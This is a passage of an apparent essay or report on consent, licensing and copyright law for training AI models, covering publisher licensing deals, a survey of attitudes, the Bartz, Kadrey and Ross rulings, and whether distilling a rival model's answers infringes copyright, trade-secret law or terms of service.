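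Writers also want pay. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain's *Writers and AI* calls AI a significant threat to writers' work and earnings, and the guild's petition calls for AI companies to be made to disclose their training data. Without disclosure, a scriptwriter doesn't know which companies to ask for payment. The Authors Guild has gone further, warning that unlicensed training "could destroy the ecosystem for books", a line reprinted in August 2026 in TechRadar's *'Unlicensed, unrestricted AI training could destroy the ecosystem for books'*. The case for pay doesn't depend on that prediction about the book trade. David Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, points out in *Unfair Learning* that developers deliberately give edited sources such as the New York Times more weight in training than posts on X. A model trained only on rougher text would be worse, even if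 the facts were the same, because it would lack the work of reporters and editors.

Atkinson mainly argues that companies should follow the same copying rules as people. A person may not photocopy a whole book and keep the copy just because they plan to learn from it. If learning excuses the copying when OpenAI does it, it should excuse everyone, and hardly anyone would have to pay for a book, film or song again. Atkinson thinks the differences between people and models give people the stronger claim to this excuse. A keen reader gets through a couple of novels a day and forgets most of them, while a developer can feed a model many thousands of books a day and the model may reproduce passages word for word.

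This works well against case 3, the pirated book, because a person would have to pay for it. It works less well against case 1, the unrestricted public page, because a person can read it without paying or asking anyone. Atkinson replies that the writer of a free page usually gets something back, such as advertising money, subscribers, a reputation or the company of people who share a hobby. The retired teacher who explained the price of pens on a forum was helping whoever came there, but a crawler takes the explanation and gives the teacher none of these things in return.

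I think the best version of the consent view is that publishing a page implies permission for ordinary visitors, but not for a use that nobody had in mind. This also explains why site owners tolerated search engines, which copy whole pages too but sent readers back in exchange. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes how AI answers broke that bargain by summarising articles inside a chatbot, often without readers clicking through to the source.

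Atkinson also objects to treating public text as free to use. People often post pirated books and paywalled articles on open sites. If developers could use whatever they found in public, someone would soon start a business copying good paywalled material onto open sites for them to find.

### Four ways to ask

The strictest form of consent is prior permission. The developer must find the owner, explain what it wants to do and agree terms before copying the text. It must also keep records of which text came from whom and treat silence as a refusal.

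Under an opt-out, silence counts as agreement. The developer checks each site for a refusal and skips the pages it covers, which takes little effort. The owner does most of the work. A robots.txt file covers only the site it sits on, so a blogger's post remains available wherever someone has reposted it, and a refusal published after training doesn't change the finished model. Some opt-outs also depend on tools that the developer has to build. Atkinson cites a report from January 2025 that OpenAI had missed its own deadline for such a tool.

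Collective licensing replaces thousands of negotiations with one. An organization signs up many owners, charges the developer a single fee for all their work, and divides the money among them. In November 2026 the Internet Licensing Collective, previously called RSL, signed Yahoo as its first customer (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective has more than 3,000 media brands and publishers as members, according to 久遠 (2026), *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*. Yahoo's fee is secret, but the collective bases its fees on revenue, so a start-up would pay less than a large company.

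The collective pays publishers by how much of their content an AI product uses and whether it credits them. Deck (2026), writing for Nieman Lab, quotes the example of an AI product that checks a fact against one publisher's article and displays detailed election results credited to the Associated Press. The Associated Press would earn more. These rules suit Yahoo's AI search engine, Scout, which fetches articles when someone asks a question. They would be hard to apply to training, because nobody can tell from a model's parameters how much each article contributed.

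With payment per crawl, a site charges for each page a crawler requests. The developer has to identify its crawler truthfully, accept the price and pay before the server sends the page. This is simple to run, but the price covers only the copy, so a developer could pay once and train ten models on it. Site owners may also earn little. At a tenth of a cent a page, a developer would pay $1 million for a billion pages, and a blogger with 200 posts would earn 20 cents.

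### What publishers have sold

The market for licensed text grew in 2025 and 2026. The New York Times made a deal with Amazon in May 2025, and that December Meta signed deals with seven publishers, including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today, to use their content in its Llama model. Condé Nast signed with Meta in 2026 (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists newer agreements between OpenAI and India's two largest newspaper groups, and between Google and both CNN and the British publisher Reach. In November 2026, Anthropic, which had relied on fair use, paid a news publisher for the first time when it signed a deal with the Associated Press (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*).

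Few of the prices are public. These are the main ones that have come out:

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years | The Media Copilot |
| News Corp | Meta | up to $50 million a year for three years | Davies |
| New York Times | Google | $100 million | The Media Copilot |
| Bennett, Coleman (Times of India) | OpenAI | perhaps $5 million a year | Tobitt |
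| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | perhaps $3 million a year | Tobitt |

People Inc. calls its arrangement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat" deal. It reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, but did not give either one's share.

The deals are good evidence that large publishers will sell and that developers can find them. Some of these companies license to one developer and sue another. USA Today's owner has a deal with Meta and is suing OpenAI, while CNN licenses to Meta and Google and is suing Perplexity. This is consistent with owners objecting more to the lack of permission than to AI itself.

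The licensing market is weaker evidence about training than it looks, though. Rob Kelly, whose count of 99 deals The Media Copilot discusses, found that the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training. Training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 per cent, as developers increasingly pay for articles to consult while answering a question. Some payments also settle lawsuits, so their price partly reflects what both sides feared a judge would decide. The Brazilian newspaper Folha, for example, settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement.

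The market leaves out most of the people who wrote the training data. Kelly says that big publishers have lawyers, small ones mostly want readers to discover them, and those in the middle have neither advantage. More than 30 US local newspaper companies, with 400 titles between them, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over unauthorised use. Joining a scheme doesn't guarantee income either, and as far as Kelly knows, the publishers in ProRata have not yet received anything. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) describes publishers working together to improve their position through common standards for licences, but such efforts don't help individuals like the retired teacher on the forum.

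The money also doesn't necessarily reach the writers. Kelly calls News Corp's income from OpenAI "gravy", because the articles already exist and selling them again costs almost nothing. But if the case for consent is that labour deserves fair pay, the reporters should get a share. Authors and publishers are already arguing over the Anthropic settlement. The Authors Guild's *Author Organizations Urge Publishers to Relinquish Anthropic Settlement Claims* (2026) asks publishers to give up their claims on books long out of print and to pay out for unregistered works.

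### A survey of the public and practitioners

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, November 2026) compares the views of people who work on AI with those of the general public. Loakman and Lin collected 336 survey responses in 2025 through university email lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and the survey-exchange site SurveySwap. They then filtered the responses, in part by removing self-described specialists who rated their own AI knowledge too low. This left 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public.

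Respondents used a five-point scale to say whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. Among the public, 90 per cent were against and 4 per cent in favour, compared with 64 per cent against and 31 per cent in favour among practitioners. The difference between the groups was statistically significant.

Loakman and Lin present this as a finding about copyrighted material, but the question gave social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples and did not mention copyright. So the respondents were objecting to something broader, which includes case 1. An opt-out would not meet the standard of "explicit informed consent".

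The respondents were self-selected, most were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and the survey was only in English. They were also more pessimistic about AI than the Americans whom the Pew Research Center surveyed: 10 per cent of the public in this study expected AI to have a good long-term effect on society, against 17 per cent in Pew's. The 90 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for any country's population, although the bias would have to be very large for the true figure to be a minority. The question also did not mention any drawbacks of requiring consent, and someone who wants consent in principle might accept less of it if told that models would cost more or contain less information. The practitioners' answers are harder to dismiss, since about 49 of the 76 opposed a practice that makes work in their field easier.

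### Objections and replies

Stout, Sperry and Ramakrishnan, in *Generative AI*, think licensing everything is practically impossible. A developer would need millions of separate agreements, and each text adds so little to the model that negotiating a license would cost more than the text is worth. Licensing collectives would cover only the owners who joined, and many independent creators would not join. A compulsory collective would include everyone but could become a monopoly, and even voluntary ones need antitrust scrutiny.

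Atkinson answers that companies have not seriously tried to build a licensing system, and that an industry with such a record of solving hard technical problems should try before declaring it impossible. This was a fair reply in 2025, and the Yahoo deal has since strengthened it a little, though a deal with one customer that has an AI search engine is far smaller than a licence for several trillion words.

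Stout and colleagues would rather police what models produce. If an output copies a novel, a court can compare the two and award damages, which is easier than valuing one novel among billions of training texts. But a model trained on a thousand gardening columns could put the columnists out of work without copying any of their sentences, and comparing texts would not reveal the harm. Whether the law recognises that kind of loss is in dispute.

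The owners of many pages cannot be found. The retired teacher may have posted under a nickname in 2009 and forgotten the password. Defenders of consent can say that a developer should leave such pages out, and Atkinson offers them some support, since no single work is necessary to train a model. But the works matter in aggregate, and leaving out every forum post whose author is unreachable might remove much of the web's informal writing from the training data. An opt-out would keep those pages, but it would treat people as having agreed when they may only have lost access to their accounts.

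Masnick and the Justice Department worry that only the largest companies could afford licences, and that concern applies here too. Atkinson thinks antitrust law should deal with dominant companies and authors should not have to subsidise their competitors. A fee that rises with revenue, like the one Yahoo pays, would also protect newcomers, but the largest publishers have been signing flat deals of $50 million a year, which would not.

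Researchers would lose too, since universities cannot match Meta's offers. Atkinson's paper is about commercial models and allows for leniency toward nonprofit research on three conditions. The licence must exclude commercial use, the licence must allow only scientific work, and the institution must check the identity of anyone who downloads the data or the model. Otherwise a company could have a university collect the text and then take the result. An institute that releases an open-weight model for anyone to use, including businesses, would not qualify.

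### When a model provider refuses

If training needs consent from every source, then case 7, the open purchase of a rival's answers, is wrong even though the buyer uses a real name and pays the bill. Anthropic agreed to sell answers but not to let competitors train on them. Case 8 would be wrong for the same reason, and its false accounts would also involve deception.

Publishers already claim the right to turn down a competitor. Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a legal search tool, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to its summaries of court decisions. Thomson Reuters refused because it did not want to help a potential rival. Ross then bought training material that another firm's lawyers had written from those summaries, and in 2025 a federal court rejected its fair-use defence. Anyone who thinks Thomson Reuters was entitled to refuse Ross needs a reason why Anthropic may not refuse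 DeepSeek.

Authors could reply that if consent protects a person's control over what they have written, a chatbot's answer may have nobody behind it whose control matters. They could add that the customer in case 7 has at least paid for the answers, while a developer who trains a model on scraped text has not paid for that text. On these replies, the novelist's refusal still counts but the company's does not, and the clause in case 7 is an ordinary contract term.

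The replies are less convincing on the other grounds. Engineers and paid writers also worked to make Claude's answers good, so a defence based on labour gives Anthropic some claim. The objection to scale applies too, since collecting millions of answers is no more like a curious customer's use than crawling is like reading. Atkinson's paper covers the copying of training data and sets aside models' outputs, but it objects to ignoring terms of service when gathering text. It would be odd to respect a newspaper's terms but not an AI company's.

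Accepting Anthropic's refusal leaves open whether Anthropic was entitled to train Claude. If Anthropic needed authors' consent and never got it, a developer that distils Claude may need to ask those authors as well as Anthropic, because the authors' work helped produce Claude's answers. Case 9, where a crawler copies one of Claude's answers from a customer's blog, is even harder. The developer might need to ask the blogger, Anthropic and the authors whose books Claude was trained on, but the page names only the blogger.

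## What the law protects in a text and in a model's output

In case 9, where a crawler copies one of Claude's answers from a customer's blog, US copyright law recognises fewer claims than the consent view does. The blogger owns the sentences they wrote, and a novelist owns any passage that Claude reproduced from their novel. Anthropic probably owns nothing on the page. The developer got all of this text the same way, so the means of access cannot explain why only some of it has an owner.

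### How training copies a text

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words a writer chose, from the moment the writer records them. It does not protect ideas, so it would not apply if training took only the ideas in a text.

But a computer has to copy a page in order to process it. The developer saves the page, removes the menus and advertisements, merges the text with billions of other pages and loads the result again whenever the training program needs it. Each step makes a copy of the writer's exact words, and the US Copyright Act gives the owner of those words the exclusive right to copy them. A developer with no licence therefore needs a defence. In the United States that is usually fair use, which a court decides by weighing four factors:

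1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Commercial use counts against the developer. Transformative use, which serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original, counts in its favour.
2. **The nature of the work.** A novel gets more protection than a directory or a factual summary.
3. **The amount copied.** A judge compares it with the whole work and with what the purpose needed.
4. **The effect on the market for the work.** This includes markets that the owner could reasonably develop later, such as film adaptations.

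The defendant has to prove fair use, and judges weigh the factors together, so a developer can win on one set of books and lose on another. The table gives the results of the three leading US rulings on AI training. "For" means the factor favoured fair use.

| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey* | *Ross*, on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For | Against | For | Against |
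| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against | Slightly for |
| Amount copied | For | Against | For | Against |
| Market effect | For | Against | For, on the evidence offered | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

### Bought books and pirated books

To build its book collection, Anthropic bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Three authors, including Andrea Bartz, sued in 2024, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on each use separately.

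Judge Alsup found that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair, according to his summary, which Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, reproduces. He also found that scanning the bought books was fair, because Anthropic only replaced paper copies with digital ones and did not pass them on. But he found that Anthropic had no right to put pirated copies in its library.

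Alsup's reasoning on the amount copied is relevant to the consent view's argument that a developer could leave out any given book. According to *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, he accepted that Anthropic did not need any particular work, but found that it reasonably needed a great deal of good writing and showed none of the copies to the public. On the market, he compared the plaintiffs' fear of competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

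The ruling is less clear on case 3, where a developer downloads a pirated book to train on. Alsup wrote that pirating a book one could have got lawfully is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer trains on it at once and then deletes it (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025, a website that follows AI copyright suits). But he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its pirated books as a permanent library, including some it had decided never to train on again. A developer that downloads, trains and deletes can therefore still argue that its case is different.

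A trial on the pirated books could have ruined Anthropic. A US court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For about 482,000 books, damages could have ranged from roughly $360 million to over $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

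The settlement doesn't bind other courts. It also offers little guidance on ordinary web pages, because it covered only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely registration with the Copyright Office. Hardly anyone registers a forum post, and a US author can't sue over an unregistered work.

### Whether competing books count as harm

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he disagreed with Alsup about piracy and market harm.

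Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reports that the alleged "unmitigated piracy" did not defeat Meta's fair use defense, because the downloads served a transformative purpose. Judge Alsup had treated building a library as a separate use, whereas Judge Chhabria assessed the downloads by what Meta wanted them for. The developer in case 3 would probably lose before Alsup and might win before Chhabria.

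In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria rejected two of the three market-harm arguments available to the writers suing Meta. The first was that Llama might give readers the books for free, but it would not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of them, even when an expert tried to make it. The second was that the writers had lost the fees Meta would have paid for a licence. Chhabria thought this was circular, since every defendant who claims fair use could have paid instead, and the question is whether the law requires them to.

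The third theory, market dilution, is the one that could change the outcome of other cases. A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands of new ones. Even if none copies a sentence from the originals, together they may take the originals' readers. Chhabria called this indirect substitution "highly relevant", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, and thought the harm would vary with the type of work. Famous novelists might lose few sales, but a flood of generated books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as quoted in Publishers Weekly. The plaintiffs had not made this argument in their complaint, so Meta won. Chhabria added that authors with better evidence would often win.

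Critics reply that copyright has never protected writers from competitors who copy none of their words. A thousand people may read the same romance novels and write their own. Alsup made this point when he compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a pupil who learns to write well cannot produce endless books at almost no cost.

The EFF supports OpenAI in the New York litigation. In *EFF to Courts*, Noble and McSherry (2026) recall that the composer John Philip Sousa expected the player piano and the gramophone to destroy music composition, and that portrait painters feared the camera. Neither fear came true, and photography led to photojournalism. Noble and McSherry think copyright should promote new markets and new creators. If they are right, an increase in new books is hardly a harm that copyright should prevent.

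The examples are good evidence against predictions of ruin but weaker evidence against paying creators. A camera maker can build a camera without copying any portraits. Player pianos did use composers' tunes, and although music survived them, Congress gave composers a fee for each mechanical copy in 1909.

Meta won *Kadrey*, but the case was not a class action, so the ruling applied only to the thirteen authors who sued. It also left open their claim that Meta had passed pirated books to other people while downloading them.

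### A competitor's training data

In September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. The three judges sided with the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters, against Ross, the start-up that Thomson Reuters had refused a licence. Ross's search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Ross got its training data from a contractor, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant.

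Nobody owns the copyright in US court opinions, and Ross had about ten million of them. But the contractor's staff found it easier to base their questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. The passage labeled a "great" answer was usually the one that Westlaw had already linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that the contractor had plainly copied 2,243 headnotes.

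Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the appeals court still found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross had taken well under 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but each was a complete work and Ross could have done without them. Its advertisements compared it with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

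The court also noted how Ross had tried to get into Westlaw. Its people used the credentials of an investor's law firm after hearing that this broke Westlaw's terms, and one employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice. This resembles the false accounts in case 8. The judges thought this conduct counted against Ross if good faith still matters in fair use, but it had little effect on the result, because Ross lost over what it copied and built.

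In the lower court, Bibas (2025) had also counted the sale of data to train legal AI as a market that Ross could harm, in a passage of *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* that Sookman quotes. Chhabria rejected much the same argument four months later. The judges disagree about whether an author loses anything when a developer trains without a licence the author could have sold. The licensing deals of 2025 and 2026 make it easier to show that a market for training data exists, but they do not resolve Chhabria's objection that the argument is circular.

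Reactions to the appeal ruling were predictable. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. The rule might apply to a headnote that restates a point of law. Ross has since asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

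The ruling is also narrower than one might expect from the first appeal. Ross's engine returned existing text and generated none of its own, as both courts pointed out. A chatbot's maker has a better argument on the first factor, because a chatbot has many purposes that a novel or a news report does not.

### The case against OpenAI

The next ruling should come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the New York Times, other newspapers and the Authors Guild. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked him in September 2026 to decide on fair use without a trial, and that in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Unions of actors and screenwriters back the plaintiffs, while library associations, the EFF and the US government back the defendants.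 The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reports that both sides have filed their final briefs and the court has yet to set a hearing.

The news publishers are claiming damages for 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If each work qualified separately for the minimum award, the damages would come to about $8 billion. The total could be much lower, because a court may count a whole issue of a newspaper as one work.

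Sag (2026), a law professor, says in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the ruling in this case will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. News reports contain more facts than novels, which helps OpenAI on the second fair-use factor. But a chatbot that summarises this morning's report also competes with it more directly than it would with a novel, which helps the publishers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It thinks that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If Judge Stein agrees, OpenAI could win on training and still owe publishers money.

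### Exceptions in other countries

Other governments have written rules for training instead of leaving judges to weigh factors. Since 2019 an EU directive has let anyone copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For text online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research institutions may copy for scientific research even if the owner objects. On the access view, the opt-out in case 2 is only a request, but under the directive it can remove a developer's copyright defence in the EU.

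Japan has no such opt-out. Since 2019, its copyright law has allowed any use that is not meant to let someone enjoy the expression in a work, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. This generally covers ordinary training. Singapore's 2021 law permits anyone with lawful access to a work, including businesses, to copy it for computational analysis, and contracts cannot override this permission. Under either law, a newspaper that puts its pages online can do little to stop developers from training on them.

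European courts have disagreed on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI, because the image generator's parameters did not store the photo agency's pictures. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that this was copying the EU exception for text and data mining did not cover. The facts may explain part of the difference, since ChatGPT could return the lyrics nearly word for word. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court let LAION, a non-profit that builds image datasets, rely on the exception against a photographer, because a refusal in ordinary English on a photo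 agency's site did not count as machine-readable in 2021.

All these exceptions limit the rights of someone who has a copyright. A developer that trains on a rival model's answers rarely needs one.

### Why most model outputs have no owner

In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the rule that copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author, and the Copyright Office had refused. In January 2025 the Office addressed the harder case, in which a person prompts the system, and concluded that prompts alone do not normally give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. A person can still own text from their prompt that survives in the answer, or their own creative changes afterwards.

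The provider has an even weaker claim than the user. Anthropic's engineers wrote the software and chose the training data, but they did not choose the words of the answer about the pens, much as the maker of a word processor does not write its customers' letters. An employer counts as the author of what its employees write at work, but Claude is not an employee. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they may have in an answer to the customer who asked for it. A developer in case 7 would therefore own the answers it has promised not to train on.

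US law protects an original selection or arrangement of unprotected items, such as an anthology of old poems, so a provider might own a large set of answers even if it owns none of them individually. But in distillation the developer writes the prompts, so the developer, not the provider, makes the selection.

Two foreign rules might produce a different result. The UK's copyright act of 1988 treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, which could mean the provider or the user. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright in a generated picture to the user who had refined the prompts, and held that the model's designer was not its author. A Chinese laboratory could cite that ruling to argue that Claude's answers belong to whoever asked for them.

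Only the authorship rule protects a US distiller from the reasoning in *Ross*. Suppose Thomson Reuters had its editors write 2,000 headnotes and had Claude write another 2,000 that were just as useful and that no editor changed. A competitor then trains a rival search engine on all 4,000. Its purpose, the damage to Westlaw and the refusal it ignores are the same for both sets, but it infringes only the editors' headnotes. If Claude's answers had a copyright owner, the developer in case 7 would look a lot like Ross, since it copies a competitor's text to build a product for the same customers. A developer that trains a chatbot on novels is less like Ross, because few people open a chatbot instead of a particular novel.

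### Trade secrets

Information can be a trade secret even if it has no author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must show that the information is valuable because others do not know it and can't easily discover it by proper means, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone got it by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means.

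A model's parameters easily pass the first test, but distillation does not take them. Sokhansanj doubts that a model's ordinary answers are secret, and this doubt is hard to answer, so Fedasiuk's case for trade secret protection has to rest on the model's behaviour as a whole.

The best authority for Fedasiuk's side is *Compulife v. Newman*. Anyone could get a quote from Compulife's database of life insurance prices on a public website. Competitors hired a hacker whose program requested every possible combination of customer details for two postal areas and saved more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the database could still be a trade secret even though every quote was public. Compulife had in effect let people take as many quotes as a human could, but a robot could take far more. The court upheld a judgment for Compulife in 2024.

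Sending millions of prompts to Claude looks similar to collecting Compulife's quotes, but it differs in two important ways. First, the quotes were entries in an existing table, so collecting them rebuilt part of it. Claude's answers do not add up to its parameters, and a student model that learns from them has its own parameters. Second, Compulife ran its website for people looking for insurance, while an API exists so that programs can send requests in bulk, and Anthropic charges for every request. It is therefore hard to argue that a program sending those requests took more than Anthropic offered.

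How the developer got access also matters here. Using false accounts is a form of misrepresentation, so case 8 could meet the test of improper means if a court first found that there was a secret. In case 7, the developer used its real name but broke a promise not to build competing models. That is not a promise of secrecy, since the customer may publish every answer. Studying a product one has bought is also close to the textbook example of reverse engineering. The provider would have the strongest claim if the developer had jailbroken the model to get its hidden reasoning, because the provider does try to keep that from customers.

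### Patents and the protection of investment

A patent does not depend on secrecy, and reverse engineering is no defence to it. But it covers a particular invention that the owner has described in public. If a company patented a new way of training a model, a rival could still distil that model without infringing the patent, provided it trained its own model in another way. In 2025 the appeals court that hears US patent cases also ruled that merely applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data does not qualify for a patent. A US patent on a training method does not stop a company from using the method in Beijing. US law does let owners act against imported products made abroad by a patented process, but the same court decided in 2003 that information is not such a product.

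The remaining argument is that a rival should not profit from someone else's spending. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). During the First World War, Britain and France barred International News Service from their cables. It copied the Associated Press's war reports from public noticeboards and early editions in the eastern states and sold them to newspapers further west, sometimes before the Associated Press's own members there could print them. The Court stopped the copying even though the news itself had no copyright, because International News Service was trying to reap where it had not sown. OpenAI makes the same complaint when it says DeepSeek tries to "free-ride."

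A claim based on the 1918 ruling would probably fail today. The ruling has lost its force as federal law and survives only in a narrow form in a few states, chiefly New York. In 1997 a federal appeals court limited such claims to cases where a direct competitor takes information that loses its value quickly, doesn't bear the cost of gathering it, and so threatens the incentive for anyone to gather it. Breaking news can meet those conditions, but a model's method for pricing twelve pens will be just as useful next year. A provider might argue that a leading model is valuable for only a few months, but its answers stay useful after it loses its lead. The distiller also pays for what it takes, though far less than the model cost to build. A claim that met these conditions would still have to survive preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that amount to copyright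 under another name.

In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) the Supreme Court rejected the argument that labour alone earns copyright. Feist, a publisher of regional phone books, had copied 1,309 listings from a small company's directory, and it won because hard work does not turn facts into original expression. Two years earlier, in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats*, the Court had struck down a Florida law against using a finished boat to mould copies of its hull, because a state could not forbid a cheap way of copying an unpatented product. Distillation copies a model less directly than a mould copies a hull, but the complaint about cheap imitation is the same.

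Even the EU's special right for databases, which rewards investment, would give a model's answers little protection. The investment has to go into collecting or checking existing data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that the cost of creating data, which is what a model does when it answers, does not count.

Congress could change this. Nine years after *Bonito Boats*, it passed a law protecting original boat hull designs for ten years. It has passed nothing similar for model outputs, so a court that treated them as property would be granting protection that Congress has not.

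### The stronger right and the charge of theft

So in US law a blogger owns a post and nobody owns most of Claude's answers, yet US officials and AI companies speak of theft mainly when someone takes the answers. The contrast is sharpest between cases 2 and 7. The developer ignores a refusal in both, but in case 2 it copies owned text without paying, and in case 7 it pays for text that nobody owns. Property law does not explain why the developer that pays should be the one called a thief.

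The contrast is weaker in case 8, because the charge there is partly about fraud, and obtaining a service by fraud can be a crime no matter who owns the words. People also use the word "theft" for losses other than those of AI companies. Alsup wrote that buying a book later would not excuse Anthropic from "liability for the theft" of the pirated copy.

The writer's right is also hard to enforce in court. The retired teacher cannot sue without registering the post and, if she registers it after the copying began, would have to prove an actual loss, which for one forum post is probably close to nothing. Fair use may defeat even a newspaper with millions of works and good lawyers. If Stein and the higher courts accept OpenAI's defence, US developers will be free to train on most lawfully obtained text, whether a person or a model wrote it. The writer could still stop a model from reproducing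 the text. Anthropic would have no such right over Claude's answers and would have to rely on its contract and its power to close accounts.

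## Whether a refusal in terms of service binds

Because nobody owns most of Claude's answers, Anthropic relies on its customers' agreement not to use Claude to build competing models. A newspaper that refuses crawlers usually has a similar restriction in its own terms of service, and often a robots.txt file as well. Whether either refusal binds a developer depends first on whether the developer agreed to it.

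### Clicks, accounts and notices

US courts look at how a user came across the terms. Clickwrap terms, which the user must click a button to accept, normally bind, while browsewrap terms, which are linked somewhere on the site and supposedly bind every visitor, normally don't. Between the two is the sign-in wrap, where a notice beside the button says that anyone who continues accepts the terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, call this a low barrier and find that many AI companies now meet it. Claude requires new users to accept its terms, and ChatGPT links to its terms on the home screen.

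The developer in case 7 buys a rival's answers under its own name, so it has agreed to the clause on competing models. The developer in case 2, which scrapes pages despite an opt-out, has probably not agreed to any terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), the court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had scraped Facebook and Instagram, because the company could read the public posts without logging in.

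A scraper that keeps returning to a site after seeing its terms may be bound by them, even if it never expressly agreed. Verio, a web-hosting company, used a program to query Register.com's database of domain-name owners every day. The terms appeared only after each answer, so Verio argued that it had never agreed to them in advance. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court rejected this argument, comparing Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand, sees the price sign on the way out, and returns the next day for another. A developer that knows a newspaper's terms and crawls its pages every day is in much the same position. This reasoning would be hard to apply to a crawler that copied a page only once.

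Contracts also bind only the people who make them. In case 8, if a laboratory gets Claude's answers through a reseller that uses false accounts, the reseller accepted Anthropic's terms but the laboratory may not have. In case 9, where a crawler finds Claude's answers on a customer's blog, the developer has no contract with Anthropic. Licences for open-weight models have the same weakness, because people often upload copies of the models with the licence changed or missing.

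### What a breach costs

Someone suing for breach of contract usually has to prove a loss, while a copyright owner who registered a work in time can claim a minimum sum without proving one. This was one reason X, formerly Twitter, lost its first attempt to sue Bright Data for scraping posts and selling them. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reports that Judge Alsup, who later decided the *Bartz* case on Anthropic's books, held that X had not alleged any damage from the unauthorized access. In another case, X is trying to revive claims against two nonprofits that scraped tweets to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeals judge questioned X's claim for contract damages.

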